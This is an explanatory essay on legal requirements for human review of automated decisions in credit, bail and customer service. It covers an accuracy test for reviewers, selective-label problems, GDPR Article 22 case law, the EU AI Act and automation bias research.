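# Requiring a human decision-maker in automated finance, justice and customer service

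## What a human-in-the-loop requirement is, and how to test whether it works

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that an automated system's output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. Legislators and regulators have written such rules, and several looser versions, for lending, policing, courts, welfare offices and customer service. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents that prescribed some form of human oversight for public-sector algorithms. They included statutes, bills, official guidance, and the manuals and court rulings around a few contested risk-scoring tools. He argued that all of them rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms well enough to catch their mistakes.

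### Where a person can enter a decision

A bank might use software to estimate each loan applicant's chance of default and refuse anyone whose estimate is above a cut-off. A loan officer may have to look at the file and sign before the refusal goes out. Or the refusal may go out automatically, and an employee looks at it only if the applicant objects. Or the applicant may be able to phone someone who can explain the refusal letter but cannot change the decision.

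A loan officer who must sign a refusal before it takes effect is a human in the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this position a gate, because no decision takes effect without the person's contribution. They count a mandatory sign-off as a gate even when signing has become routine, but add that being a gate is different from overseeing well. If the refusal instead takes effect automatically unless the officer vetoes it within an hour, she is what they call a switch, someone who can redirect a process that otherwise runs without her.

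Some laws create reserved decisions, which only a person may make, whatever tools assist. The version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making that Green surveyed required a human to make the final decision when a federal decision had a high or very high impact. On paper, the software advises and the official decides. But an official who adopts the advice every time looks, from the outside, much like one who signs off on whatever the software has decided.

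Review on request means that a human reconsiders an automated decision when the person affected asks for it. The European Union's consumer credit law, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, gives this right to loan applicants whose creditworthiness a lender has assessed using automated processing. They may also ask for an explanation of the assessment and give their own point of view.

The right to reach a person is weaker still. It lets a customer speak to a human representative, who may or may not have power to change anything. California's AB 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When a customer asks for a person, the firm must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment time within one business day, according to the National Law Review's *California's New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service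 Access*. While the bill was pending, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, asked lawmakers to clarify whether any live representative would satisfy the rule or only one able to resolve the customer's problem.

Evidence that one of these arrangements works does not show that the others do, because the people in them see different cases and hold different powers. The loan officer who signs off on decisions sees every file, and most of the files are sound. The employee who handles objections sees only the few refusals that applicants chose to contest, since nobody appeals against a loan they got. The telephone representative may have no say in the outcome, so a study of waiting times can show that customers reach her quickly without showing that any refusal was changed. Appeals may work even if loan officers accept bad scores without checking them, so frequent successful appeals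 are not evidence that the sign-off works.

### What the person is for, and what the person costs

Legislators who require a human decision-maker usually want fewer wrong decisions, less discrimination, and someone answerable for the result. They usually also want applicants to have a hearing, where someone listens to circumstances the form didn't cover. Green reads the policies as an attempt to keep the accuracy and consistency of algorithms while adding the discretion and due process that people expect of officials.

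Human review adds salaries and delays decisions. Two reviewers may also disagree about the same file, where the software would have returned the same answer twice. A deadline can make service worse for customers already on a call. Opponents of AB 1609 argued that a fixed time limit would push agents to end calls faster to reach the next customer, as PYMNTS reported in *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*.

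Reviewers also make mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system misses. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an automated output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. The same workforce can show both, and Green cites experiments in which people discounted accurate advice and relied on inaccurate advice. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

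Counting errors can test whether having a person involved makes decisions more accurate. A hearing may also be worth having even if the refusal stands, and error counts cannot disprove that.

### The accuracy test

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. A reviewer looks at all of them, corrects a share *d* of the wrong outputs (the detection rate) and wrongly changes a share *f* of the right ones (the false override rate). Without review the error rate is *e*. With review it is

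e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

that is, the errors the reviewer missed plus the errors the reviewer made. This is lower than *e* only if *ed* exceeds *(1 − e)f*, or, rearranged,

d/f > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every incorrect one. For any system good enough to deploy, that number is large, so the reviewer has many more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. A reviewer who overrides at random, with *d* equal to *f*, helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

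The figures in the table are illustrative and come from no actual lender or court. Each row has 1,000 cases.

| System errors | Detection rate | False override rate | Errors fixed | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 100 | 40% | 2% | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 20 | 40% | 2% | 8 | about 20 | about 32 |
| 20 | 40% | 0.5% | 8 | about 5 | about 17 |

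If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if the share of errors she corrects is more than nine times the share of right outputs she wrongly changes. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the right outputs fixes 40 errors but introduces 45, so the bank would have done better without the review. If she wrongly changes only 2%, the bank ends up with 22 fewer errors. At ten minutes a file, the thousand reviews take about 167 hours, or about 7.6 hours for each net correction. That much work may be reasonable for a mortgage but far too much for a store card.

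If the software improves until it errs in only 20 cases out of 1,000, the reviewer's detection rate must be more than 49 times her false override rate for her to remove more errors than she adds. A reviewer with rates of 40% and 2%, who was worth her salary when the software made more errors, now adds more than she removes. Cutting her false override rate to 0.5% would reverse that, but each net correction would then take about 54 hours.

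The detection rate can change as the system improves. In face recognition, where reviewers check whether the software has matched the right person, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that even untrained people catch some false matches, but they catch a smaller share when the operator uses stricter security settings. Presumably the false matches that survive a strict setting are the ones that look most like true ones. The reviewers' own false-positive rates also varied nearly twofold across four commercial algorithms. A detection rate measured on last year's system may therefore be too high for its successor, for which the ratio to beat has also gone up.

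Telling reviewers to be more suspicious is a weak remedy. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, distinguishes between how well a person can tell a signal from noise and how much evidence she requires before acting. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies this distinction to people who take AI advice, with one parameter for how well they tell correct advice from incorrect and another for how readily they accept advice in general. In this model, people do better to lean towards accepting advice when the AI is more accurate than they are.

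A reviewer who catches 40% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs can catch more errors by acting on less evidence, even if she gets no better at telling errors from correct outputs. If she lowers her threshold until she wrongly changes 10% of correct outputs, she will catch about 70% of errors under the usual bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory. That catch rate would look good in an annual report, but in 1,000 files with 100 errors, she would fix 70 errors and spoil 90 correct outputs.

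An override rate does not show whether a reviewer is removing errors or adding them. A reviewer who overrides 58 files in 1,000 may have fixed 40 errors and spoiled 18 right outputs, or fixed 13 and spoiled 45. The bank has 22 fewer errors in the first case and 32 more in the second. Overall accuracy is a better measure, but it still combines the two effects. As *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out, it does not show whether a new design has changed how much evidence people want before they act. An auditor therefore needs *d* and *f* separately. The reviewer also needs the power to act, since one who spots every error but is not allowed to correct any has a detection rate of zero. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats noticing a problem and being able to intervene as distinct requirements.

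Errors rarely do equal harm, though this section has so far counted them equally. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give each type of error a weight. In a bail hearing, one type is requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, and the other is releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime. Weighting errors can change whether a reviewer is judged to help. The reviewer who fixed 40 errors and introduced 45 reduces total harm if each error she fixed would have done twice the harm of each one she introduced. Statistics cannot supply the weights, so someone has to decide how many cases of needless bail are as bad as one missed court date.

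A test for discrimination has to count errors separately for each group. For example, suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants and 100 system errors. If a reviewer catches 40% of the errors in both groups but wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs in the first and 5% in the second, total errors fall from 200 to 183. But the first group now has 78 errors and the second has 105, when both had 100 before review.

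Review on request can make a reviewer more useful, because applicants help identify the system's errors. Suppose 60 of the bank's 1,000 applicants object to a refusal, and the refusal was wrong for 30 of them. The system's error rate among these files is 50%, so a reviewer helps if she corrects wrong decisions at a higher rate than she reverses right ones. The reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong decisions and reverses 5% of right ones did more harm than good when she reviewed every application, but here she fixes 12 refusals and wrongly reverses one or two. The other 70 errors remain, because nobody asked her to review them.

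Green objects to this form of protection because people must ask for review after the harm has happened, and many have neither the means nor the knowledge to do so. Others may stay silent because they fear that a complaint will count against them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives this possibility as a reason not to judge an objection process by the number of cases it receives. A low count can mean that there are few errors or that people are afraid to object. The paper recommends also checking whether people can use the procedure, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction and whether the same fault recurs.

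### Outcomes that nobody sees

The test assumes that someone can tell a wrong output from a right one. This is hard for a refused loan, because an applicant who never got the money can neither repay nor default. The decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, a problem researchers call selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. Defendants who are released may turn up for trial, fail to turn up or commit another crime, but nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists credit repayment, hiring, child-welfare assessment and medical testing among the fields with the same problem.

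A bank finds out whether a loan was sound only if it makes the loan, either because the computer and the officer both approved it or because the officer overturned the computer's refusal. The bank can therefore count the wrongful refusals that the officer corrected but not the ones she let stand, and it needs both numbers to compute a detection rate. It also can't count the good loans she refused after the computer had approved them. Since the bank's records show an officer's bad approvals but not her wrongful refusals, a manager who judges officers by those records will reward caution whether or not it is accurate.

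Past data do not show how detained defendants would have behaved if released. A model trained only on people whom a judge released is based on people the judge already thought safe, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) pointed out early on. An analyst also cannot simply match each detained defendant with a released one who has the same record, because the judge may have seen something that the record lacks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) identifies this as a complication in comparing algorithms with human decision-makers.

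Some errors avoid this problem because an auditor can check them against a rule or a calculation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare hotline where a fault had produced miscalculated risk scores. The researchers compared the score call workers had seen with the score the tool should have shown, and found that workers were more likely to override when the displayed score was badly off. This is evidence that people can catch a machine's error in live work, but a miscalculated score is a different kind of mistake from a correctly computed score that turns out to be a poor forecast.

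For forecasts, randomisation partly solves this problem, and Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out how far. A court gives the judge a risk score in a randomly chosen half of its cases and withholds it in the other half. Randomisation makes the halves alike, including in the unknown share of people who would behave well if released without cash bail. The court sees that good behaviour only in the people it releases without cash bail; the others get cash bail needlessly. If the half with scores has five more well-behaved releases per hundred cases, it must also have five fewer cases of needless bail per hundred, although nobody knows how much needless bail there was in either half. The method requires that defendants not know whether the judge saw a score, since knowing might change how they behave.

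This gives the difference between a judge with a score and a judge without one, but not the exact performance of the score alone. When the score favoured release and the judge imposed cash bail, researchers cannot observe what the defendant would have done if released without bail, so they can only put upper and lower bounds on the score's performance. A lender can grant loans to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and absorb the losses, but courts can hardly do the same with defendants.

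### Better than what?

The same result can look like a success or a failure depending on the comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. People with the AI were therefore 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

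The same experimenters ran the same design on bird photographs, where the AI again scored 73%. People alone scored 81%, and people working with the AI scored 90%. The ratio to beat was 73 to 27, or about 2.7, in both tasks. People beat it only in the bird task, where they knew something about the material. In the other task they were barely better than chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues use "augmentation" to mean that a human and an AI together do better than the human alone, and "synergy" to mean that they do better than either one alone. Their 2024 analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations outperformed humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but fell short of the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI.

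For generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set, and found that humans working with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also tested the AI by itself, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The overall pattern is easier to believe because it agrees with the older analysis, whose data people had gathered by hand.

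Legislators should compare a rule that adds a human sign-off to automated loan refusals with the system running alone. The accuracy test makes that comparison, but neither average quite does. The nearest figure in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues comes from experiments in which the AI alone beat the human alone, where the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Where the human was stronger, the combination beat the human by 0.46. Results varied enormously between experiments, and few participants had a loan officer's training or as much at stake, so these numbers are more a reason to test a particular bank's review process than a forecast of the result.

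Where the law requires a person to make a decision, the useful comparison is between that person's decisions with and without the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that allowed some comparison of this kind, and also of the judge with the risk score alone. On interim data, access to the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Decisions based on the score alone tended to be worse than the judge's, whether or not the judge had seen the score, mainly because the score recommended cash bail for more people who would not have needed it. These results support keeping the judge more strongly than they support showing the judge the score.

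## What general laws count as human involvement

The best-known general rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Banks, employers and online platforms all have to follow it. Because of the word "solely", Article 22 may not apply if a person takes part in the decision, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much a person has to do to count as taking part.

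### Article 22 step by step

The Court of Justice (CJEU), the EU's highest court, set out the conditions in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Under its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention.

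A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

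Article 22 is worded as a "right", but the CJEU treats it as a prohibition in principle, so a bank can break the law even if no applicant complains. This partly answers Green's objection to protections that people have to ask for, though applicants must still ask for human intervention.

Human involvement can therefore matter under Article 22 at two points. The article may not apply if a loan officer makes the decision before the refusal goes out. When it does apply, one of its safeguards is having an employee reconsider the refusal after an objection. The text doesn't specify what either person must know or read, or how long they should spend on a file.

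### The incentive to add a signature

In *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), used to define a solely automated process as one that is "totally automated". Read literally, this definition would let a lender avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve every refusal. The lender would no longer need one of the article's three grounds for making solely automated decisions, and applicants would lose their rights under the article to human intervention and to contest the decision. The lender could also argue that it no longer had to give applicants "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR requires at least for decisions under Article 22.

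Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a bank has 1,000 applicants and 60 of them object to a refusal. Reviewing each objection for ten minutes takes ten hours. If an employee instead spends thirty seconds on each of the 1,000 files before the decisions go out, the work takes a little over eight hours. On the literal reading, this cursory sign-off not only takes less time but also removes the duty to offer a proper review, even though a reviewer is most likely to do some good on the 60 contested files.

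The EDPS warns against assuming that a human supervisor makes a decision non-automated. It argues that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and arrange oversight accordingly. This is advice on running such systems, and the EDPS expressly says it is not interpreting the law. Since 2023, two courts have used different arguments to make it harder for organisations to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person sign off.

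### When the score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, declined to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

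The CJEU ruled that Article 22 still applied to SCHUFA. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way. SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically, so the "solely" condition was met before any loan officer was involved.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have made one, and OQ could not use the GDPR to find out from SCHUFA how it had reached her score. The bank usually could not tell her either, because it would not have that information. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting one decision between two firms.

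The judgment did not ban credit scores. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to decide whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for using it.

The ruling's effect on a bank that calculates its own scores is less clear, because such a bank can explain its method and the gap that worried the judges is smaller. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment broadly. In their view, the test is whether the final decision rests decisively on the automated one, even if the responsible official has real power to depart from it. If they are right, Article 22 still applies to many refusals that a loan officer signs.

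A careful reviewer can still rely heavily on a score. The system in the earlier example errs in 20 cases out of 1,000. Suppose an officer corrects 40% of those errors and wrongly changes 0.5% of the sound outputs. She is a good reviewer by the accuracy test but overrides only about 13 files in 1,000, while a colleague who never reads the files overrides none. A judge who looked only at how often low scores led to refusals could hardly distinguish the two. The SCHUFA test gives applicants a claim against whoever calculated an influential score, but it is a poor way to find out whether the person using that score reviewed the file.

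### What Uber could not show

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human involvement in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software checked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. According to the company, two employees then made the final decision, following protocols that required them to examine facts beyond the software's output.

That satisfied the district court. De Clercq, a law firm, reports that the two employees had to agree before an account could be closed, after an investigation that also drew on their own knowledge and experience. As described, this is a stronger check than most lenders have.

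The appeal court overturned the ruling in April 2023. Turner (2023) reports that the judges found Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three of the four drivers won because Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or heard their side. The fourth lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the court thought made human intervention plausible enough.

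Uber also had little evidence from its other cases. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court had no examples or figures showing that the Kraków risk team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and then decided their cases based on the conversation. A company in Uber's position needs records of what its reviewers did, because a written procedure can't replace them.

The court did not examine whether the reviewers were accurate. Interviews are valuable because they can bring out facts that the software lacks, but the driver who got one still lost his account. The court also sensibly did not require Uber to show that reviewers overruled the software at some minimum rate, since an override rate is a poor measure of the quality of a review.

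In its own comment on the case, BDK Advokati took a stricter view: the reviewer should be authorised and competent to change the decision, and should base it on all the relevant data. Europe's data protection authorities had taken much the same position in their 2018 joint guidelines.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in a further case involving Article 22, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The CNIL, the French regulator, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. In a report carried by Euronext, Uber said that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that the fraud suspensions were usually brief. It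 also called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

A driver whose account is temporarily suspended can't earn, even if an employee looks at the case before the suspension becomes permanent. Because temporary suspensions are included, a firm that places its reviewer at the last step may have made an automated decision several steps earlier, much as SCHUFA did when it calculated a score.

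### Who must enable oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. High-risk uses include credit scoring, education, public services and criminal proceedings, with some exceptions. The European Commission expected 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk, according to Laux and Ruschemeier.

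The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that develops a system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). If a bank buys a credit-scoring system, the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under Article 14, the software firm must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 26(2), the bank must assign that oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support".

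Article 14 also requires that those people be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier believe is the first cognitive bias named in EU legislation.

Laux and Ruschemeier think the software firm should not be the only party with a duty of awareness. The firm controls the interface and the instructions, but not how many files the bank gives each officer, how tired she is, or whether her manager blames her for overrides. Psychologists have linked automation bias to workload and working conditions as well as to design. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should extend the duty to deployers, such as the bank, wherever they control the causes, but the article doesn't mention automation bias.

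A provider might also try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual warning that people tend to trust machines too much. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this is not enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and an untested warning may change nothing. Conversely, a bank could reduce automation bias by giving officers fewer files, without making them more aware of the bias. The Act refers to awareness, but applicants need officers to catch more errors.

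Proving a breach would be difficult. One bad decision can't prove automation bias, since the officer might have made the same mistake without the software. Psychologists usually establish it through experiments over many decisions, but re-running a bank's review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses instead. An expert could check what officers had learned about automation bias, or look at the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

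Even the expert may not know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from hiring. A provider states that its system should invite candidates from each group at a rate at least 80% of that for the most successful group. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the threshold. The employer's overseer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. If she approves the list, an investigator cannot easily tell whether she deferred to the machine or made a defensible judgment.

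Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about overcorrection. A provider can protect itself by designing an interface that constantly casts doubt on the system's output. Officers would then override the system more often, including when it was right, which would harm the bank and its applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have preferred human mistakes to machine mistakes for the sake of human autonomy. That could justify the rule, but anyone who defends it this way has to accept that the total number of errors might go up.

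Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. They write that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be ideal, but they doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. They also point to a loophole. A provider may classify its own system as not high-risk if, for example, the system isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias can make that review weaker than the provider assumes, and no authority checks the classification before the system goes on sale.

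These duties do not yet bind providers or deployers of high-risk systems. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). When they apply, they will not replace Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bank could train its overseers exactly as the AI Act requires and still make an automated decision under the GDPR if its officers' decisions rest decisively on the score.

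In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. That would make automated decisions easier to justify and give companies less reason to add a token reviewer. The proposal is separate from the amendments to the AI Act and has not become law. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, an unofficial reference page, still lists the 2016 wording as in force in the EU.

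### Tests in the UK, California and Colorado

The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act's wording therefore rules out a token signature, so a court does not have to interpret "solely" broadly to reach that result. The Act also allows most automated decisions without one of the three European grounds, as long as the organisation informs people, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and provides human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data.

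*Human review*, part of the ICO's audit guidance, states that the Act's data protection provisions are now in force but still refers to the old Article 22. The ICO expects reviewers to have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge a decision. It also wants organisations to train reviewers, give them a manageable caseload, and log each override with the reasons for it.

An auditor can calculate the override rate from a log of this kind, but not the detection rate, because the log doesn't record errors the reviewer missed. One of the ICO's optional suggestions is to run "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. A bank could estimate the detection rate this way by slipping known errors into an officer's files and counting how many she caught. The ICO also recognises that reviewers can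 introduce errors, and recommends having a way to re-examine or overturn their decisions, for instance if there is "one rogue human reviewer".

California has the most explicit definition. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyse it alongside any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The state's privacy agency completed these regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision-maker. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

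A California lender has the same incentive as a European one to involve a person in the decision, but that person must do more than sign off on it. If the lender automates the decision, it must generally let consumers opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the result. The regulations thus let a business choose between involving a person in making the decision and offering human review on request, and they describe the reviewer's task in both cases.

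Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first passed, let people appeal adverse decisions about them if a high-risk AI system had been a substantial factor. The appeal had to include human review where technically feasible. The act did not require an appeal when it would not be in the person's interest, for example because delay could endanger their life. It did not specify what the reviewer had to know or read. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators could not agree on a rewrite and postponed it to 30 June 2026.

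| Rule | What the reviewer must know | What she must examine | What she must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Enough to be competent to decide the case | All the relevant data | The decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's capacities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | The output, correctly interpreted | The output, which she can disregard or reverse; she can also stop the system |
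| UK Act, with ICO guidance | Enough, by training and experience, to challenge the system | The system's outputs, in the time the case needs | The decision, independently of those who run the system |
| California regulations | How to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | The decision |
| Colorado act, as passed in 2024 | Not specified | Not specified | The adverse decision, on appeal |

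Most of these rules require the human decision-maker to have authority, which is hard to verify from a job description. The EDPS notes that staff may leave an output unchanged because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. It also cites the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to set grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and an external group of expert advisers had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

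None of the rules sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or a maximum rate at which they may wrongly override the system. A bank could satisfy California's definition with an officer who understands the score, studies the file, has full authority and still makes the decisions worse. These conditions are probably necessary for useful review, and they are easier to check than accuracy.

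### Costs and Brazil's veto

In 2024, California's privacy agency estimated that its draft rules would directly cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. That figure is far more than the cost of human review alone, because the package also included cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments. The agency later narrowed the rules on automated decisions, partly by dropping behavioural advertising from them, and lowered its estimate. A lender still could not use the total to decide whether to hire reviewers, because that choice depends on how many decisions the lender makes and how long each review takes.

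Brazil dropped a human-review requirement mainly on grounds of cost. Its 2018 data protection law let people ask for a natural person to review decisions based solely on automated processing. An executive measure removed the words "natural person" later that year. Congress tried to restore the requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that clause in July. In his veto message, he argued that human review of every such decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. He also predicted that it would harm credit-risk analysis, reduce lending and affect prices, inflation and monetary policy.

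Those predictions assumed a heavier burden than the clause necessarily imposed. Companies would have had to re-examine an automated decision only when someone requested a review. The clause also required the national data protection authority to consider a company's size and nature, or the volume of its data processing, when it wrote the detailed rules, which could have spared many start-ups. The concern about lenders was better founded, since a bank with millions of automated decisions could face many requests even if only a small share of applicants objected. After the veto, Brazilians kept the right to ask for a review, but a company may let software carry it out.

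## Why reviewers miss machine errors, and when they catch them

A loan officer can have all the knowledge, time and authority these laws require and still approve a computer's mistaken refusal. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied why this happens, first with flight simulators and later with doctors, recruiters and civil servants. In some experiments people followed bad advice from a computer, and in others they rejected good advice. The experiments put people in quite different situations, which partly explains the different results.

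### Omission and commission

Researchers usually divide automation bias into two kinds of error, following a definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 study of hiring, quotes this definition. A person makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it. She makes an error of commission when she follows the system's wrong advice, typically without checking it against other information she has.

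A bank officer makes an error of omission when software meant to flag forged payslips misses one and the officer, who has come to rely on the flags, approves the fraudster's loan without looking at the payslip. It is an error of commission to refuse a loan because the software reports a default that belongs to someone else with the same name, even though the dates of birth don't match.

Omissions seem to be harder to catch than false alarms, since a false alarm at least shows the reviewer where to look. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies published since 2015. In one of them, Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing when the AI had missed a target than when it had wrongly reported one.

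### An early experiment with a flight simulator

The best-known early evidence comes from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on the same set-up, has the fullest figures. Eighty undergraduates used a simple flight simulator for eight trials of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed a point on a map or when a gauge went into the red.

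Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the mistake.

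In the 1999 paper, the students with the aid did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it. The paper's abstract says that the students without the aid outperformed the others, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that the volunteers with automation had not come close to those flying on instruments alone. Both statements are true of the events the aid missed, but not of the full set.

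The averages also allow a rough version of the accuracy test. A student who always obeyed the aid would have been right on 88 of the 100 events. The students were right on about 5.6 of the 12 events where the aid was wrong, a detection rate of 47%, but they were wrong on about 5 of the 88 where it was right. Some of those five errors were probably slips made while steering rather than decisions to overrule the aid. Overall, the students gave less than one more correct response per hundred events than the aid would have given alone.

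The students followed the aid's instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Excessive faith in the aid therefore doesn't explain their behavior well.

### Why checking lapses

In 2012 Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and research on human-computer interaction, all older than today's AI. They pooled a handful of healthcare experiments and found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. At that rate, doctors who would misjudge 20 of 100 cases on their own would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice. The review found that experience and confidence in one's own judgment made these errors somewhat less likely, while workload, time pressure and a trusting disposition made them more likely.

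Later studies support some of these factors better than others. Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is still the most reliable protection. Confidence alone is less reliable. In one study, less experienced doctors remained vulnerable even when they felt confident.

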